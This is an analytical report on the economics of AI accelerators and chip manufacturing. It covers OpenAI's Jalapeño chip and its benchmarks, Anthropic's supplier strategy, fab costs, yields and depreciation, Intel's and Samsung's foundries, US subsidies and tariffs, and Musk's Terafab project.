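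OpenAI has kept to its timetable, but only in a narrow sense. In June 2026 it had samples of its Jalapeño chip running in its laboratory, and Axios reported that Broadcom expected Microsoft and other partners to start using the chip commercially before 2027. In August, OpenAI told Axios to expect a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027 (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). Late that month, Shan and colleagues wrote that it would be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples. A week later, on 2 September, Broadcom said it had started shipping the chip. Both accounts may be right, because OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in late August, and Broadcom can ship chips before OpenAI and Celestica have tested them and built them into racks.

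As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced that Jalapeño is serving customers. A small first installation before the end of the year would meet the original target, but it would leave nearly all of the 10 gigawatts for the following three years, an average of more than 3 gigawatts a year.

### How good is Jalapeño?

A chip first reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes an answer, which depends mainly on memory speed. OpenAI tried to build a chip that does both well. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes 64 processing sections, each paired with its own slice of high-bandwidth memory so that data travels a short, predictable distance. A rack connects 128 chips, and 16 racks form a pod of 2,048.

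In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI ran three openly available models, two of them from other developers, on a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis and compared Jalapeño with two Nvidia accelerators, the GB200 and GB300. It divided the work each chip did by the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying each result by the rated power gives the work done per chip, which is the relative performance that matters for the break-even calculation.

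| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño's peak work per watt (Nvidia = 1) | Jalapeño's peak work per chip (Nvidia = 1) | Lowest response time, Jalapeño | Lowest response time, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.11 | 1.03 s | 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 1.65 s | 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 1.56 s | 5.31 s |

At peak output, one Jalapeño does about four-fifths of the work of an Nvidia GB300 on half the rated power. It also answers a single user much faster. OpenAI reports some far larger ratios, up to 104 times the throughput, but these compare the chips at the GB300's top speed per user. At that speed, the GB300 does about 1% of the work it can do at peak, so almost any chip that can serve each user faster would show a huge advantage.

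SemiAnalysis staff watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that Jalapeño's answers on a set of mathematics questions were about as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the benchmark used single exchanges with a long prompt and a short reply. An AI agent's work may involve hundreds of exchanges, which puts a heavier load on the systems that store and retrieve earlier context. Shan and colleagues had not seen results for that kind of work. In SemiAnalysis' own comparison, Jalapeño came out ahead even though Nvidia's chips had the advantage of a technique for predicting several tokens at once, which Jalapeño did not use.

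The bigger problem is that the tests compared Jalapeño with older Nvidia chips. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, and can read 15.4 terabytes per second. A GB300, with older memory, can read 8. Some of Jalapeño's lead in response time must come from the memory, and Nvidia's Rubin also has HBM4. Shan and colleagues argue that Rubin is the fair comparison, since Nvidia was already starting to deliver it in August. They report that Nvidia claims a Vera Rubin rack does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 rack. OpenAI's best result for Jalapeño against the GB200 was 1.9 times. The two figures come from different tests, so their ratio would prove little, but they make it hard to believe that Jalapeño is much more efficient than Rubin. Tan claimed only that the two chips were comparable on OpenAI's own work.

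That could still be a good result if the chip is cheap enough. Tan said that Jalapeño runs leading models at half the cost of a merchant accelerator. Nobody outside the two companies has confirmed this, and the actual saving depends on what OpenAI pays Broadcom. Jalapeño's performance relative to the GB300, about 0.8, is better than the 0.6 assumed in the earlier break-even example.

Jalapeño also did well in the tests on models from other developers, so its advantage doesn't come mainly from tailoring the chip to OpenAI's own models. OpenAI says the lead is wider on its own most advanced models, but it has published no figures for them. Moving software to the chip was also quicker than sceptics of custom chips might have predicted. With the help of its coding tools, OpenAI's team got the three models running at high performance within two months, although none had been in the original production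 plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts.

OpenAI will still need Nvidia. Jalapeño isn't designed for training, and most of its arithmetic speed is in a 4-bit format that may be too imprecise for training. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, told Axios that the company would keep using chips from several suppliers, including Nvidia and AMD. Ho also said OpenAI needs so many Jalapeños itself that it can't imagine when it could sell them to anyone else. A second generation is well into development.

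### Anthropic buys other companies' custom chips

Anthropic uses custom chips at a large scale without having designed one. It trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's accelerators. In October 2025 it announced a deal with Google for up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Two months later, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order.

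Millward reports that the first gigawatt Broadcom is supplying to Anthropic was being deployed by September 2026. Broadcom had closed $35 billion of financing for it in June, as part of a partnership with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The partnership is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. If each gigawatt needed as much financing as the first, 20 gigawatts would need about $700 billion.

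So far, Anthropic has got chips sooner by buying them than OpenAI has by designing its own. Anthropic had hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips available while OpenAI's Jalapeño had not yet taped out. Anthropic also avoided the risk of a failed first design, and it can use competition among its three suppliers to negotiate better terms. But its engineers have to write and maintain kernels for three families of chips, and two of the suppliers, Google and Amazon, are also shareholders in Anthropic and sell competing AI models.

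Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to design its own chips. The timing makes sense because Anthropic plans to use many gigawatts, and one gigawatt can power roughly 350,000 chips of the GB300's class, more than the break-even number in most of the earlier examples. But a chip begun in 2026 is unlikely to handle much of Anthropic's computing before 2028, so until then it will have little effect on which suppliers the company depends on.

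### Announced and installed gigawatts

Most of the large numbers in these agreements describe plans. Tom's Hardware put OpenAI's total hardware commitments at about 26 gigawatts in October 2025. Three months later, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported an estimate that all the AI chips in the world needed a little over 10 gigawatts. OpenAI had therefore announced plans for about two and a half times as much capacity as was installed worldwide.

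Chips can also be finished and paid for before they are running. Tan said that Broadcom expected to ship $350 billion of AI chips to its largest customers over two years, but that the 30 gigawatts involved would not necessarily all be running by then. Tan thought Broadcom could ship significantly more if it were confident that customers would install the chips on time. Unfinished buildings and the memory shortage can both delay installation. A developer estimating when it will have more computing therefore needs to consider data centres and memory contracts as well as its chip order.

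### How far has reliance on Nvidia fallen?

Custom chips have reduced reliance on Nvidia most at Google, which can do much of its own work on TPUs. Anthropic and Amazon have a viable alternative to Nvidia for part of their work. Reliance has fallen only slightly so far at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough lower limit on Nvidia's share of the hyperscalers' computing power. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All of them except Oracle design their own accelerators. Even if every chip outside these five companies came from Nvidia, it would still have to supply over 40% of the five companies' computing power to reach 60% of the world total. The real share is higher, because other owners also use AMD's and Huawei's chips.

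Nvidia's revenue rose 103% in the year to October 2026, and custom chip sales are growing faster from a much lower base. Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026) put Broadcom's AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended in August, 221% more than a year earlier. Custom accelerators made up 73% of that, or about $12.2 billion, which is roughly a ninth of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October. This comparison understates how much computing customers get from custom chips, because Broadcom's price excludes memory and Amazon's Trainium doesn't go through Broadcom. But the figures suggest that custom chips have so far taken a share of Nvidia's growth without reducing its sales.

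Developers that switch to a custom chip depend more on Broadcom, but it is probably a cheaper supplier. Broadcom told investors that custom accelerators have lower margins than its other products and are reducing its overall margin. Customers can also move some of the work to MediaTek or Alchip, as Google and Amazon have done. OpenAI has less freedom for now because it relies on Broadcom to help design its first chip, supply the network switches and arrange finance for the data centres. If the two companies fell out, OpenAI would have to replace its design partner, its network supplier and some of its funding at once.

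Custom chips haven't reduced reliance on TSMC, which makes them for all five of the largest designers and also makes Nvidia's chips. Reliance on the memory makers may have grown. Each Jalapeño carries 216 gigabytes of HBM4, which would cost about $11,400 at the price Bernstein forecast for 2027. If a gigawatt powers 700,000 of these chips, twice the number of GB300s because each uses half the power, their memory would cost about $8 billion. Broadcom's forecast works out at about $12 billion per gigawatt for its own products. A developer that stops paying Nvidia's margin may still spend much of its money on memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and may have to negotiate for scarce supplies with far less buying power than Nvidia.

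OpenAI has started to look for a second manufacturer. It said in September 2026 that it was working with Samsung on next-generation chips (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*, 2026). Based on this, Tom's Hardware suggested in *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* that OpenAI might order from both Samsung and TSMC because it needs so many chips. Samsung could offer wafers and memory together, which would make both easier to get in a shortage, but trouble at Samsung could then cut off OpenAI's supply of both.

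## What does a chip factory cost, and when does it pay?

A new fab for the most advanced chips costs $20 billion or more, and the owner spends nearly all of it before selling a wafer. The cost of each chip depends on how many wafers the fab processes and how many of the chips work. A foundry that sells wafers loses money quickly if its fabs stand idle, but a company that can't get enough accelerators may be able to tolerate a half-used fab, because the silicon is a small part of an accelerator's price.

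### What the money buys

In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which would probably pay for four or more plants, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is an average of at most $25 billion each. Some of the plants will do advanced packaging, which usually needs cheaper equipment, so a wafer fab may cost more than the average.

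Machines typically account for 70–80% of the cost of a fab, and the building and its clean rooms for most of the rest. The most expensive machines are ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which print the finest patterns and cost around $200 million each. A newer version, High-NA, costs nearly twice as much. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, the company plans to wait until 2030, when Wei expects High-NA to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. A fab also needs hundreds of other machines to deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer. Once it is running, the owner pays for blank wafers, chemicals, gases, electricity, spare parts and a few thousand staff.

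The owner also needs a manufacturing process to run on the machines. Wei said that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Adding a fab can be much quicker when the company already has the process and the engineers, as TSMC did when it announced an extra 3nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in October 2026. That fab should be in production in the first half of 2028.

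### TSMC's spending and margins

In July, TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, while analysts had expected $53.6 billion (S&P Global, 2026). Advanced processes account for 70–80% of the budget, older specialty processes for about 10%, and packaging, testing and masks for most of the rest. In October, the company left the budget unchanged even though it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The budget is roughly a third of the year's expected revenue.

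TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, as 张 reported in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. It was building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five. Analysts' forecasts for its 2027 spending averaged $75 billion, and UBS expected $90 billion.

TSMC can afford this because its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 59.5% a year earlier (TSMC, 2025). Fuller fabs explain part of the rise. In April, TSMC (2026) named higher utilisation as the main reason it expected its margin to improve the following quarter. But it expected the new 2nm process to take 3–4 percentage points off the gross margin in the second half of the year, because a new production line incurs its full cost from the start but takes time to reach full output.

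Most of that cost is depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads an asset's price over its useful life. TSMC writes off its equipment over about five years, so about a fifth of a machine's price counts as a cost each year, whether or not the machine is in use. After those five years, the machine can keep making chips with no further depreciation. TSMC's 5nm and 7nm processes still brought in 38% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it has already written off some of the equipment that runs them. A newcomer would have no income from older fabs to support its new ones.

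### The cost of a wafer and a chip

Suppose a company builds a chip factory for $20 billion, writes it off over five years, and can start 20,000 wafers a month. Depreciation is $4 billion a year, or about $16,700 per wafer at full capacity of 240,000 wafers a year. At 60% utilisation, the factory starts only 144,000 wafers, and depreciation per wafer rises to about $27,800. A wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size. If 60% of them work, each wafer yields 36 good chips.

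| Utilisation | Yield | Depreciation per wafer | Depreciation per good chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | $16,700 | $460 |
| 60% | 60% | $27,800 | $770 |
| 100% | 20% | $16,700 | $1,390 |
| 60% | 20% | $27,800 | $2,310 |

All these inputs are illustrative, and the fab in the example may be expensive for its size. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in 2023 that a 2nm fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, or $9,300 of depreciation per wafer. Writing off the machines over eight years, as Intel does, would reduce the example's $16,700 per wafer to $10,400 without saving any cash.

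Suppose a foundry owns this fab, sells each wafer for $30,000, and spends $6,000 per wafer on materials, power and other costs that rise with output. When the fab is full, it earns $1.8 billion a year after depreciation. At 60% utilisation, it loses $540 million a year. It breaks even at 69%, before paying for any research. The foundry can't escape the loss by raising its price, because customers could go to a competitor with fuller fabs.

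An AI developer can compare a fab's depreciation per accelerator with the price of buying one. Nvidia's B300, which contains two large chips, costs an estimated $35,000. Depreciation on two chips from the example fab would be about $930 when the fab is full and $1,540 at 60% utilisation. The difference, about $620, is what a retail customer pays to rent a GB300 for just over five days. Even in the worst case in the table, depreciation is about $4,600 per accelerator, or 13% of Nvidia's price. If the developer would otherwise have gone without the chips, the fab could be worthwhile even if it ran badly by a foundry's standards.

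However, at 20% yield, the full fab produces 2.9 million good chips a year instead of 8.6 million, so it does much less to relieve the shortage. A developer that can't also get enough memory and packaging will be left with unfinished processors.

Research could cost more than the factory. If the owner spent $5 billion a year developing its own process and used it only in this fab, research would add $20,800 to the cost of each wafer, more than depreciation does. TSMC's operating expenses, most of which go on research, were about $3.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that was only 7.8% of its revenue. A newcomer therefore has a strong reason to license a process or work with an established manufacturer.

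The case for tolerating idle capacity also depends on the shortage lasting. Wei expected demand to remain very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. A company that starts from nothing in 2026 and needs five years or more to reach high volume might open its fab just as accelerators become easy to buy.

### Why foundries with many customers learn faster

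A single speck of dust or a slightly misplaced line can make a chip fail. Engineers improve yield by measuring the defects on finished wafers, tracing them to a machine or step, changing it and checking the next wafers. Engineers at a fab that processes more wafers have more evidence and more chances to test a change.

Economists call this learning by doing. Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied memory chips and found that production costs fell about 20% each time a company's cumulative output doubled. If the same rate applied to processors, a foundry that had made eight times as many chips as a competitor would have about half the competitor's costs. They also found that companies learned about three times as much from a chip they made themselves as from one made by another company, so a newcomer can't rely on the rest of the industry's experience.

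The size of the chips matters as well. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and any defect ruins a chip, so

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. A large accelerator chip has an area of about 8 square centimetres, and a phone processor about 1. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, only 20% of the large chips work, but 82% of the small ones do. By the time engineers have reduced defects to 0.064 per square centimetre, the yields are 60% and 94%.

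A foundry with phone customers can therefore sell most of what it makes on an immature process while its engineers learn. Phones still provided about a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2026. A fab that makes only large accelerators has to throw away much of its early output. Designers can reduce the waste by including spare circuits, so that a chip with one defect may still be usable, or by dividing a large chip into several smaller ones.

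Having many customers also makes it easier to keep a fab full. TSMC is converting some of its 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips and shifting work between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines, which it can do because it has orders for all three. It also compares its customers' forecasts. Wei said that each forecast is honest, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is optimistic. TSMC marks down the total and then checks whether its customers' data centres are being built. An AI developer with its own fab would have only its own optimistic forecast.

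The number of customers matters less than the volume they bring. Intel made almost nothing but its own processors, yet it led the world in chip manufacturing for decades because it sold so many of them. It lost the lead as phones and then AI accelerators brought more volume to TSMC. An AI developer that needed millions of accelerators a year might have enough volume to learn quickly, but it would lack a range of chip sizes and other customers to fall back on.

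### Intel's search for customers

Intel has tried since 2021 to fill its fabs with other companies' orders as well as its own. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has given this foundry business a higher priority than some investors expected when he took over. The business has lost money in every quarter since Intel began to report its results separately in 2024. LaPedus calculated in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* that the losses had reached $28 billion by June 2026. They rose to about $30 billion in the third quarter.

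| Quarter of 2026 | Foundry revenue | Revenue from outside customers | Operating loss | Loss as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.4 billion | $0.17 billion | $2.4 billion | 44% |
| Second | $5.8 billion | $0.29 billion | $2.1 billion | 36% |
| Third | $6.7 billion | about $0.4 billion | $1.9 billion | 28% |

Intel's results are improving as volume grows. It cut the cost of 18A, its newest process in production, by 40%, but its foundry still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Outside customers still contribute very little, because foundry revenue includes sales to other Intel units (Xinhua, 2026, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*). Subtracting the $6.3 billion of internal sales reported for the whole company (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*)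 from foundry revenue leaves an estimated $0.4 billion from outside customers in the third quarter.

The foundry's loss depends partly on what Intel's product groups pay for its wafers. Those groups made an operating profit of $5.3 billion in the third quarter, so Intel as a whole was profitable. This supports the argument that a company can tolerate a loss-making fab if it needs the chips. Intel can't make server processors fast enough to meet demand, and expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

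Intel expected its PC revenue to fall by more than 20% in the last quarter of 2026, according to *英特尔：PC先塌，代工仍“稍后再说”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Intel can move some of the capacity this frees to server chips, but it has few outside orders to fill the rest.

An accidental explosion in October halted production at Intel's Fab 28 in Israel for about two weeks. Intel estimated that the stoppage would reduce its fourth-quarter revenue by $300 million and its gross margin by about two percentage points. Based on its forecast for the quarter, those figures imply about $430 million less gross profit. The company lost more profit than revenue because it had to scrap wafers and pay for the idle plant.

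Outside customers are hard to win because they want proof of good yields before they place large orders, and Intel needs large orders to improve its yields. Switching foundries is also slow, taking about five years according to Wei. TSMC gains if customers believe this estimate, but Intel's experience gives the estimate some support. In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A, the process after 18A, if it couldn't find a significant outside customer.

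Intel's prospects look better now. John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc, estimated in the summer of 2026 that the yield of Intel's 18A process had risen from 65% to 85% in a quarter, compared with 90% for TSMC's 2nm process. These yields are hard to interpret without knowing the chip size. If Vinh's figures apply to chips of 1 square centimetre, the same processes would yield about 27% and 43% on accelerator chips eight times as large.

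Vinh also believed that Intel had won Apple as a customer for 18A and 14A, and work from Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. LaPedus points out that some of these customers may want only packaging. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have already ordered Intel's EMIB-T packaging, an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS. Wei welcomed the competition because TSMC's shortage of packaging was limiting its customers' growth, and therefore TSMC's wafer sales.

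Intel has been much less specific. On the October call, an analyst asked when outside customers would move from evaluation to tape-out. Tan said some packaging customers would be ready to announce orders within two quarters but gave no timetable for 18A or 14A. Intel's shares fell nearly 30% during trading the next day, mainly because of weak forecasts for PCs and profit margins, though the lack of foundry customers also disappointed investors.

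The company has raised $23 billion by selling shares, and the US government owns part of it. It planned capital spending of $20 billion in 2026, about a third of TSMC's, and its chief financial officer said it would probably not have positive free cash flow in 2027. Few AI developers could sustain losses on this scale for long without similar help.

### Samsung's empty and then crowded fabs

Samsung's foundry lost billions of dollars a year from 2022 because it didn't have enough orders to pay for its fabs, according to Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years*. Samsung could keep going because of its memory business, which has become extremely profitable. Samsung announced a fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021, but delayed equipping it because it lacked customers. Machines are most of a fab's cost, so waiting for orders before buying them is much cheaper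 than equipping a fab that then sits idle.

The $16.5 billion Tesla contract gave Samsung a reason to finish the Taylor plant. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) describes the effort to speed up the work for Tesla. In October, Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Austin chip workforce shrinks 32% as Taylor 2nm fab nears opening*, still expected the fab to start operating by the end of 2026 and gradually increase its 2nm output. Samsung is also building a second fab there.

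TSMC's capacity shortage has also helped Samsung. *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that Samsung's foundry could be almost full in the second half of the year. By December, Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung because TSMC didn't have enough 2nm capacity (Lee, 2026, *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*).

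Full fabs have not yet clearly made Samsung's foundry business profitable. Farooqui wrote in June that analysts expected a profit by the third quarter. In late October, 고 (2026), in *엔비디아·브로드컴 손잡고 美테일러 증설···삼성 파운드리 반격*, still described a return to profit as something Samsung hoped for. Vinh put the yield of its 2nm process at only 50–60%. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argued that Tesla's deliveries and possible orders from Broadcom depend on yields at Taylor. Tesla may give Samsung the volume it needs to improve those yields, but Tesla has to accept the risk of Samsung learning on its chips.

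### Building in the United States instead of Taiwan

TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. The building for its second Arizona factory, announced in December 2022, is finished. Production there should start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than TSMC had planned but nearly five years after the announcement. Exyte, which builds chip factories, has estimated that construction takes about 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan.

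Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States vary widely. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, put it at about 50% in 2022. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in July 2025 that AMD's chips from Arizona would cost 5–20% more than those from Taiwan. The research firm TechInsights estimated that the cost of processing a wafer differs by less than 10%, reasoning that the machines cost much the same anywhere and that labour is less than 2% of the total. Construction is more expensive in Arizona, but the building is the smaller part of a fab's cost.

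TSMC's accounts suggest a larger gap, at least in the early years. The company expects new overseas fabs, in Japan and Germany as well as Arizona, to take 2–3 percentage points off its gross margin at first and 3–4 points later. In 2025 it projected a reduction of only 1–2 points for the year, according to Taiwan News. A reduction of 2–3 points equals about $0.9–1.4 billion a quarter at the third quarter's revenue of $46.7 billion.

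If overseas fabs bring in a tenth of TSMC's revenue, charge the same prices as the fabs in Taiwan and lower the company's overall margin by 2.5 points, their own gross margin would be about 44%, compared with 69% in Taiwan. Each dollar of sales would then cost them 80% more to produce. The 10% share is a guess, but any plausible figure gives a much wider gap than TechInsights found. Both can be right, because TechInsights compared the same wafer in both places, whereas TSMC is comparing new, partly filled fabs abroad with large, full and partly depreciated ones in Taiwan. The disadvantage should therefore shrink considerably as the Arizona site grows and ages.

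The Arizona subsidiary's results fit this explanation. TSMC's financial statements show that the subsidiary lost about NT$14 billion ($440 million) in 2024, when it had almost nothing to sell. It made a profit of NT$4.7 billion in the first half of 2025, after production began, but only NT$41 million in the third quarter. Each new fab at the site will add start-up costs, so profits may remain uneven for years. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona and is studying a site in Texas. It has also discussed working with Musk's Terafab project, on condition that TSMC operates the factory.

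### What subsidies and tariffs change

For large projects, US tax credits are worth more to chipmakers than grants. TSMC's grant of up to $6.6 billion is 2.5% of its Arizona commitment. Congress raised the tax credit in 2025 from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment. If all of the $20 billion in the earlier example qualified, the owner would get back $7 billion, and depreciation would fall from $16,700 to $10,800 per wafer. That saving probably exceeds the extra cost of building in Arizona. The credit applies only to projects that begin construction before the end of 2026.

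A subsidy this large makes a fab cheaper to build, but the owner still has to find customers and raise the yield. A fab that gets the credit but runs at 65% of capacity has the same depreciation per wafer as a full fab without the credit, so low utilisation can cancel that saving. Intel and Samsung both had government support in the United States while their foundries were losing billions.

Tariffs can create customers for domestic fabs by making imported chips more expensive. If a wafer costs $3,000 more to make in Arizona and holds 36 good chips, the extra cost is about $170 for an accelerator with two of them, far less than the $8,750 that a 25% tariff would add to a $35,000 accelerator. But when the United States introduced a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026, it exempted chips for American data centres, so most AI developers in the country had no new reason to buy from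 a domestic fab.

The threat of wider tariffs gives TSMC a reason to build in the United States. In a trade agreement announced the same month, the US government offered to let Taiwanese companies that build fabs there import up to 2.5 times the capacity they are building, tariff-free, during construction. This rewards TSMC for expanding in Arizona while it still supplies American customers from Taiwan. The tariff helps a new American foundry less as a result, because TSMC, its strongest competitor, can avoid it.

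## Can an AI developer own a chip factory?

No AI developer makes its own advanced chips yet. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spent about a year trying to finance a network of chip factories before settling for chip design. Elon Musk's companies have got further with Terafab, a chip complex in Texas. Its first concrete footings were in place by September 2026, and Musk hopes to reach volume production there about two years later.

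### Altman's network of fabs

In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that Altman had been seeking billions of dollars in the Middle East for a company that would make AI chips to compete with Nvidia's. By January 2024, the plan had grown to a network of chip factories, and Altman had discussed raising $8–10 billion from G42, the Abu Dhabi company now building Stargate UAE. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the project might need $5–7 trillion. Worldwide chip sales in 2023 were about $530 billion. According to The Information, the money would have come from many investors over several years and paid for land, power and data centres as well as chip factories.

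Altman wanted investors to pay for the fabs, TSMC or another established chipmaker to build and operate them, and OpenAI to promise to buy much of the output. This would have avoided the problem of OpenAI's inexperience, but it needed TSMC's cooperation. The New York Times reported that Altman talked to TSMC about 36 fabs and that its executives found the idea absurd. TSMC's C.C. Wei said publicly in June 2024 that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe". TSMC had reason to be careful even if investors paid, because the new fabs would have competed with its existing ones for customers if demand for AI chips had fallen.

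US officials worried more about the investors, because the UAE had close ties to China and the plan could have given Emirati investors a large share in the production of advanced chips. Altman met Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, to seek government support. An Emirati stake in American plants might also have needed approval from the committee that screens foreign investment. In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the fabs because of the cost and time. OpenAI was working with Broadcom to design a chip, which became Jalapeño, for TSMC to make.

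Altman's forecast of demand has held up better than the plan. TSMC's capital spending was about $30 billion in 2024, and it budgeted twice as much for 2026 but still couldn't make enough chips. The 26 gigawatts of hardware that OpenAI had announced by October 2025 would cost about $1.6 trillion at Jensen Huang's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt of data centre.

### Terafab's purpose and partners

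Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, and SpaceX has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. At Tesla's annual meeting in 2025, Musk said that even in the best case, suppliers would make fewer chips than the company needed. Blackridge Research's *Intel Joins SpaceX Terafab Project* quotes his conclusion: "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips". Tesla and SpaceX announced the project in March 2026 and plan to use its chips in cars, robots and satellites that work as data centres. Jon Peddie Research's *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* puts the split at 25% for robots and vehicles and 75% for space.

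The plan for Terafab is to design chips, make masks, process wafers for both processors and memory, and package the chips on one site. SpaceX expects this to shorten the time between chip versions. Using one site should save some shipping and waiting, and Terafab's engineers could put an urgent test wafer ahead of everything else. But a wafer still takes three to four months to go through an advanced process, wherever the fab is.

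Intel joined Terafab in April 2026. Jon Peddie Research reports that Terafab is licensing Intel's 14A process and that Intel won't operate the factory. Tesla has hired Gary Jiang, who spent 17 years at Intel, to manage the licence. Intel and Musk's companies have confirmed much less. Cherney (2026) noted in *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* that they had not revealed how they would work together. SpaceX's prospectus for its share sale described only a "general framework" with Tesla and Intel, and left the details to later agreements.

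A licence would suit both sides. Intel needs outside customers for 14A, and Terafab would avoid years of research. But Intel has not yet made 14A chips in volume, so Terafab's engineers would be learning to run a process that Intel was still improving. TSMC normally debugs a new process in its own fabs before offering it to customers.

Musk did not accept TSMC's condition that it operate the factory, and later said Terafab would do so, according to Cherney. Accepting would have meant giving up much of the control that ownership is supposed to provide, because the operator decides which wafers go first and how engineers deal with faults. In return, Terafab would have had the most experienced operator in the industry.

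### What the different totals pay for

Terafab has two sites. Tesla is building a research fab beside its car factory in Austin, and SpaceX is building the production complex in Grimes County, about 90 miles to the north-east, on the site of a former coal power station. News reports have given at least five cost figures for the project, but the figures cover different things.

The lowest cost estimate for SpaceX's Texas chip factory is $10.3 billion, from the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), a state tax document that includes SpaceX's application. It covers only the part of the first phase in the Anderson-Shiro school district. The site extends into a second district, Iola, which probably accounts for most of the difference between that figure and the $16.8 billion that the governor announced in August for the whole first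 phase. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas* gives the cost as $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion with every planned expansion. SpaceX's state application gives the same two figures as a range for up to four phases. The often-repeated $25 billion figure seems to come from the press, and Tesla has never published a breakdown of it.

| Figure | What it covers |
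|---|---|
| $10.3 billion | First phase, Anderson-Shiro school district only |
| $16.8 billion | First phase, whole site |
| $25 billion | Early press estimate with no published breakdown |
| $55–119 billion | Up to four phases |
| About $5 trillion | Bernstein's estimate for a terawatt of computing a year |

The *Project Description* for SpaceX's third phase says that each phase could make chips independently and that the company would decide on the next one only after finishing the last. The third phase would cost about $23.8 billion in Anderson-Shiro alone. Construction of the second phase would run from 2029 to 2031, according to the Texas Comptroller's summary. The 35% federal tax credit could be worth up to $5.9 billion on the first phase, but a phase that starts in 2029 would probably miss the credit's deadline unless Congress extends it.

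### Construction and schedule

By late September 2026, construction of the fab in Grimes County had begun but had only reached the foundations. Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, described drone photographs showing concrete footings on a large rectangular foundation, steel bars ready for the next sections, and land clearing that was still spreading. None of the footings had been there on 11 September.

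On 20 October, Musk told investors that Terafab aimed for volume production in the third quarter of 2028, and called the dates "very aggressive". That would be about two years after the first footings were laid. At Exyte's average of 38 months for building a fab in the United States, construction would finish in late 2029.

SpaceX's tax application also makes 2028 look early. Based on the application, the comptroller projected taxable property in Anderson-Shiro worth $109 million in 2027, $2.6 billion in 2028 and $6.6 billion in 2029. Texas generally values property as of 1 January, so SpaceX seems to expect much of the equipment to arrive during 2028. Once equipment arrives, a fab normally needs months of adjustment before it can make chips in volume.

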